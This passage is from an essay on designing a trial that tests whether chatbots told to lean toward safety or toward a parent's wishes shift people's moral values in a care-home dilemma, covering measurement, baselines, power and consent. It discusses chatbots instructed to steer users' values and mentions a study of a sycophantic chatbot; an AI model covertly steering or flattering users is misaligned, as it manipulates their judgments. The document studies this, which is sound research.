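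The researchers also randomize three features of the presentation. The care home comes either first or last. The risk of a serious fall appears either as "a third lower" or as "6 in 100 instead of 9 in 100" (invented figures). In the chatbot groups, the recommendation comes either before or after the reasons. To control these features, the researchers write the opening message for the two chatbots that lean toward an option. For the ordinary chatbot, software can put the model's recommendation at the start or end of its first reply.

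A gap between versions that order the options or place the recommendation differently is a sign of steering, because neither change gives anyone a reason to care more about safety. A gap between the risk formats is harder to interpret, because people who read only "a third lower" may be wrong about how common falls are.

### Asking about facts and weights separately

To detect false beliefs, the researchers ask how many of 100 people like Ruth's mother would have a serious fall within a year at home, and how many would in a care home. They compare the answers with the figures they had supplied. They also ask how likely she is to be content in each place, because a chatbot can change beliefs that statistics can't settle.

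Asking people to rate how bad a broken hip would be, or how bad it would be to spend their last years somewhere they had asked not to go, gives a first estimate of their weights. A better estimate comes from their answers to many short cases that state the facts and vary them. Before her chat, Ruth gave safety a weight of 0.6 and her mother's wishes a weight of 0.4. If a move adds 5 points of safety, she favours it as long as it sets back her mother's wishes by less than 7.5 points, because 0.6 × 5 = 0.4 × 7.5. The table shows how this tipping point changes if her weights become equal, and if a constant one-point push against moving affects every answer.

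| Safety gained by moving | Tipping point before the chat | After a value shift | After a constant push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 6.5 |

A correction about falls would not change the first column of tipping points, because each case states its own facts. The value shift lowers every tipping point by a third, while the push lowers each by 2.5 points. A researcher who used only cases with a safety gain of 5 could not distinguish the value shift from the push.

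Real people don't answer this consistently, so the researchers would estimate the weights for a whole group by fitting a line:

log odds of moving = intercept + a × safety gained − b × cost to wishes

A push changes the intercept, while a value shift changes the ratio of a to b. If the chatbot only confuses people, the facts will affect their answers less, so a and b will both shrink, but their ratio should stay about the same. The statin trials could not distinguish these effects because everyone considered the same benefit and the slope only related choices to ratings.

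The held-out dilemmas should include some in which the same value favours a different action. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) separates agreement with an advisor's decision from agreement with its reasons in a related way, using dilemmas in which either of two opposed values can support either option. In the trial, one case could concern a father who wants to leave his own house for a care home where his friends live, although an infection is spreading there. Someone who now gives more weight to old people's wishes should be more willing to let him go, while someone who learned only that old people belong at home should be less willing. Other cases could have nothing to do with old age, such as one about a young man with epilepsy who wants to swim alone.

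Participants answer one set of held-out cases the same day and a different set four weeks later, so they can't repeat remembered answers. Researchers randomize which set comes first, because one set may draw more answers that favour safety than the other.

Finally, everyone decides how to divide a £97 lottery prize between a charity that fits alarms and handrails and one that helps disabled people to live where they choose. The half who gave a first view of Ruth's case also say at the start how they would divide it. The researchers pay the charities according to the winner's final choice. Participants can't keep any of the money because that option would test their generosity, which the chatbots never discussed.

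### When the scale changes instead of the value

A person's rating can change because the numbers on the scale have come to mean something different to them. Researchers who study patients' quality of life call this kind of change response shift. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) defines it as an observed change that isn't fully explained by a change in what the researchers meant to measure, and describes three processes that can cause it.

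| Process | Example from medicine | Example from a trial of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration: points on the scale change meaning | After the extreme pain of renal colic, someone rates unchanged back pain 3 out of 10 instead of 5 | After reading about a fatal fall, someone rates a broken hip as less bad than before |
| Reprioritization: some parts become more important | After a disabling car crash, relationships matter more to someone's quality of life than physical ability | Someone gives more weight to wishes relative to safety |
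| Reconceptualization: the idea itself changes | After depression, someone counts exhaustion as part of mental health | Someone starts to count loneliness as a danger to safety |

Reprioritization can make scores hard to compare in a study of quality of life, but it is the change researchers are looking for in a trial of moral advice. In such a trial, researchers can mistake recalibration and reconceptualization for reprioritization.

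A questionnaire has measurement invariance if it works the same way on each occasion or in each group. Suppose the trial asks three questions about safety and three about wishes. A factor model uses the answers to estimate each person's underlying concern for safety and for wishes. A question's loading is how strongly its answers follow the concern it measures, and its thresholds are the levels of concern at which people move from one response to the next.

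*Longitudinal Internal Validity of the Quality of Life after Brain Injury* tests these properties in order. It first checks whether the same questions still belong together, since a change would suggest reconceptualization. It then requires equal loadings on both occasions and treats a worse fit as a sign of reprioritization. Last, it requires equal thresholds and treats a worse fit as a sign of recalibration. If the questionnaire passes all three tests, a difference in average scores can reasonably count as a difference in the underlying concern.

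Quality-of-life researchers look for reprioritization in the factor loadings because they treat pain and friendship, for example, as parts of one overall quality of life. If the trial treats safety and wishes as two separate concerns, a value shift should instead appear as a rise in one concern relative to the other on a questionnaire that has passed the tests.

These tests are fallible. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* warns that apparent reprioritization may be recalibration, or the reverse, and that the factor method assumes most people shift in the same direction. A trial of advice might break that assumption if a chatbot moves some people towards safety and others away from it. Response shift may also turn out to be a small problem. Verdam, van Ballegooijen and colleagues (2021), in *Re-evaluating randomized clinical trials of psychological interventions*, looked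 for it in trials of therapies that aim to change how people think. They found signs of it in all the treatment groups and some of the control groups, but allowing for it barely changed the estimated benefits. The choices with stated facts also offer some protection, because they don't require people to put a number on how much they care.

### What a baseline does to the answer

Asking people for their first view makes the trial more precise, but it can also change what they say later, by making them want to be consistent or perhaps by leading them to guess what the study is about. Questions can change behaviour too. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests and found that asking people whether they will do something makes them slightly more likely to do it (d = 0.24). The effect was larger for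 behaviour that is easy and socially approved, which could well include ringing an elderly parent.

A baseline question makes the comparison between groups misleading if it changes how people respond to the advice, but not if it changes everyone's answers equally. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) found no such problem in six survey experiments. But *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) found that, among 13,163 American adults, effects were on average 20% smaller when people answered twice (confidence interval 11.5% to 28.5%). It still recommends asking twice in most studies, because the gain in precision usually outweighs the reduction in effect size.

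A then-test skips the baseline and asks people afterwards what they used to think. Quality-of-life researchers use it so that both ratings come from the same understanding of the scale, but it suits studies of moral advice badly because it relies on people knowing whether their views changed. Among Jordan and colleagues' participants whose answers had changed, half said their view had stayed about the same, and another 11% reported a change in the wrong direction.

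A Solomon four-group design measures the effect of taking a baseline measurement. Researchers randomly assign people to advice or no advice, and separately to a baseline or no baseline. A Norwegian study of sex education shows why this can matter. *Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?* (McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues, 2011) reproduces its figures for students who had had sex before the study. The table shows how many had used a condom the last time they had sex, measured six months after some of them had trained to teach other students.

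| | Questionnaire beforehand | No questionnaire beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 70% (51 of 73) | 43% (21 of 49) |
| No training | 51% (76 of 148) | 52% (69 of 133) |
| Difference | +19 points | −9 points |

A trial would have found a benefit from the training only if it had given students the questionnaire. The questionnaire made no visible difference on its own, but it may have made the training more effective by prompting students to think about their own behaviour. The training's estimated benefit was about 28 points larger with the questionnaire than without it, but the rough 95% interval runs from 7 to 48, so the size of this gap is very uncertain. After 12 months the differences between the groups were no longer reliable.

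McCambridge and colleagues found only ten suitable studies of this kind, and few showed that a baseline measurement changed a programme's effect. In one, home visits to encourage cervical screening raised attendance less among women interviewed beforehand (6 percentage points) than among the others (13 points), although chance could explain the difference.

Korfage and colleagues' tamoxifen trial had three of the four groups in a Solomon design. They could not check whether early questions changed the effect of the website, because every woman who read it had answered them. The dementia-care trial would take a baseline from half of each group and let the other half go straight to the advice. *Awareness, Understanding and HIV Stigma in Response to Undetectable = Untransmittable Messages* describes a Solomon design in an online experiment on framing, so the approach is practical on the internet.

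### How many people the trial needs

Power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. To compare two groups with 80% power and the usual 5% threshold, researchers need roughly:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the statistical power. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, the standard deviation was about £24.2. Detecting a difference of £5 would take 15.7 × (24.2 ÷ 5)², or roughly 370 people per group, and the experiment had about 140. Answers may vary more or less when people divide money between two charities than when they decide how much to keep, so the dementia-care trial would need a pilot to estimate its own standard deviation.

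A baseline reduces the number of people needed because it accounts for some of the variation in how much people give. The required number is then the earlier formula multiplied by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between first and final answers. In the donation experiment r was about 0.83, which makes 1 − r² equal to 0.31, so about 115 people per group would be enough. If asking twice shrinks the effect by a fifth, from £5 to £4, the number rises to about 180, still less than half of the 370 needed without a baseline.

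That correlation came from people who named a sum twice within minutes. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found a correlation of 0.66 between moral ratings made a week apart. At that level, the trial would need about 210 people per group, or about 260 if a fifth of them failed to return. Studies that plan for large effects need far fewer people. Teng and colleagues assumed a large effect and calculated that they needed at least 21 people for their main analysis.

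Leaving half the sample without a baseline reduces precision somewhat. At a correlation of 0.83, each person with a baseline provides as much information as about 3.2 people without one. A sample split evenly between the two needs about 175 people per group, or 875 across all five groups, provided the advice has the same effect on both halves.

A Solomon design can test whether measuring a baseline distorts the effect. With the same 875 people, it would have a good chance of detecting a distortion only if the effects with and without a baseline differed by about £12 or more. Detecting the £1 difference expected from Jordan and colleagues' results would take roughly 24,000 people per group.

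Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, explain why it is risky to run such a test and ignore the problem if the result isn't significant. They studied experiments in which each person receives two treatments in turn, and the first may affect the response to the second. When they altered real survey data to create this effect, the standard test failed to detect it. They recommend that researchers argue for their assumption directly and report how wrong it would have to be to overturn the conclusion. The same advice makes sense for combining data from people with and without a baseline.

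Comparing subgroups takes many more people. Suppose researchers want to know whether the safety chatbot has more influence on people who first wanted Ruth's mother to stay at home. If half the sample leaned that way, each subgroup has half as many people, which doubles the variance of its estimated effect. Subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again. Detecting a £5 difference between the two effects therefore takes four times as many people as detecting a £5 effect, or about 460 per group even with a good baseline. Detecting a £2.50 difference would take about 1,800. Without a baseline, the numbers would be about 1,470 and 5,900, and the researchers would not know who had leaned which way.

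### Telling the explanations apart

No single result would identify a value shift, but the explanations predict different patterns.

| Explanation | Beliefs about Ruth's mother | Choices when the facts are stated | Held-out cases after four weeks | Versions with different order or wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better information | Closer to the true figures | No change | No change | Agree once people know the same facts |
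| Framing | Little change, unless a format misleads | At most a passing push on every answer | No change | Differ |
| Value shift | No change needed | One value counts for more relative to the other | Change in the same direction | Agree |
| Copying the verdict | No change needed | More answers that match the verdict | The father who wants to move gets the wrong answer for the supposed value | Agree, or differ if an early recommendation is easier to copy |
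| Noise | No consistent change | No consistent difference between groups | No consistent difference between groups | No consistent difference |

Several of these things can happen in one conversation. A chatbot might tell people how distressed some residents become after a move, which changes a belief, and the new belief might lead them to give more weight to wishes. If readers of the decision aid learned the same fact and their weights stayed the same, something else about the conversation probably changed the chatbot users' weights.

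The researchers should also name one main outcome before they start. If they test 20 unrelated outcomes and there are no real effects, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be statistically significant at the 5% level. The best candidate is the weight people give to wishes relative to safety in the held-out cases after four weeks, compared between those who used the safety chatbot and those who used the wishes chatbot. The researchers could then use the charity choice to check whether the change extends beyond answers on a screen.

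### What the chatbot said

A chatbot told to favour safety may not do so, especially if the user argues back. If its replies mentioned wishes as often as safety, finding no influence would mean little. The researchers therefore need to read the conversations, or have a reliable program do it. Maier and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to record features of their chats, and a research assistant independently coded a tenth of them. The team dropped five features on which the two coders agreed too little (a kappa below 0.60, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). In the dementia-care trial, coders could count the reasons given for each side, check the figures, and note whether the user asked for the risk in another format.

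The main analysis should keep all participants in their randomly assigned groups, including those to whom the safety chatbot conceded. It would concede most often to people with strong opposing views, so excluding them would leave a group that was easier to persuade.

Users also influence a chatbot through their first message. Rahman and colleagues limited this by starting every conversation with the same request for "the main things worth weighing". Even so, the median length of the first reply ranged from 87 to 191 words across the three companies' models, so researchers comparing models should expect them to differ in more than their values.

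Companies can change or withdraw a model during a trial. Rahman and colleagues recorded the versions they used, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so others at least know what they tested. In a longer trial, researchers should recruit for all five groups every day so that an update can't affect one group more than another. They could also send the chatbot the same test messages each morning to see whether its replies have changed. An open model that they run themselves would stay the same, but it might differ from the chatbots most people use.

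### One conversation or many

People who ask a chatbot about a parent's care may return to it every week, and small effects could add up, depending on how fast they fade. In the study of political persuasion, roughly 40% of the immediate effect remained after a month. If every conversation had the same effect and 40% of it remained after each month, monthly conversations would build up to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 times the effect of one conversation. Weekly conversations, with about 81% of the effect remaining from one to the next, would build up to about five times.

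These figures assume that people never tire of the argument, which is doubtful. When Ibrahim and colleagues had people talk to a sycophantic chatbot for three weeks, the participants' certainty did not build up. The dementia-care trial could test whether the effect accumulates by randomly assigning people to have either one conversation or four, a week apart, about different cases but with the chatbot leaning the same way each time. The researchers should also ask everyone whether they discussed Ruth's case with a chatbot of their own. People in the no-advice group could easily do so during the four weeks, which would make the trial's chatbots look less influential.

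### Consent to being persuaded

Teng and colleagues did not tell participants that the chatbot had instructions to change their moral judgments. Rahman and colleagues concealed that they were measuring changes in values, but explained this at the end and let people withdraw their data. Maier and colleagues promised participants that the study involved no deception. Secrecy makes people less likely to resist the chatbot or give the answers they think the researchers want, but it also prevents them from deciding whether to let someone try to change their values.

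The case for secrecy is weaker if telling people about the attempt to persuade them leaves its effect largely intact. When Costello and colleagues told people that an AI would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory, the AI was still about as persuasive as when they weren't told. That may not hold for moral questions, but the dementia-care trial doesn't need full secrecy. Before people agree to take part, the researchers could tell them all that some of the chatbots have instructions to favour one side, and that they won't find out which kind they had until the end. This warning might make all the chatbots less persuasive than they are in ordinary life, in which case the trial would underestimate their influence.

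The four-week delay also means that people could act on the advice before the researchers explain it. Someone deciding about a parent's care that month should not take part. Excluding these people means the trial can't show how chatbots affect those with the most at stake, but randomly assigning them a one-sided advisor would be hard to justify.

A final explanation may not undo the influence either. Warnings after the fact did not reduce the effect of biased writing suggestions, and much of the effect of a preselected option remained after people learned about it. The researchers should therefore give people the best arguments for the side their chatbot neglected, and also tell them what it was set up to do. For a fair debrief-and-revise test, they could ask a random half of participants to reconsider Ruth's case just before the explanation and the other half just after it. The first half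 would show how many people change their answer simply because they are asked again.
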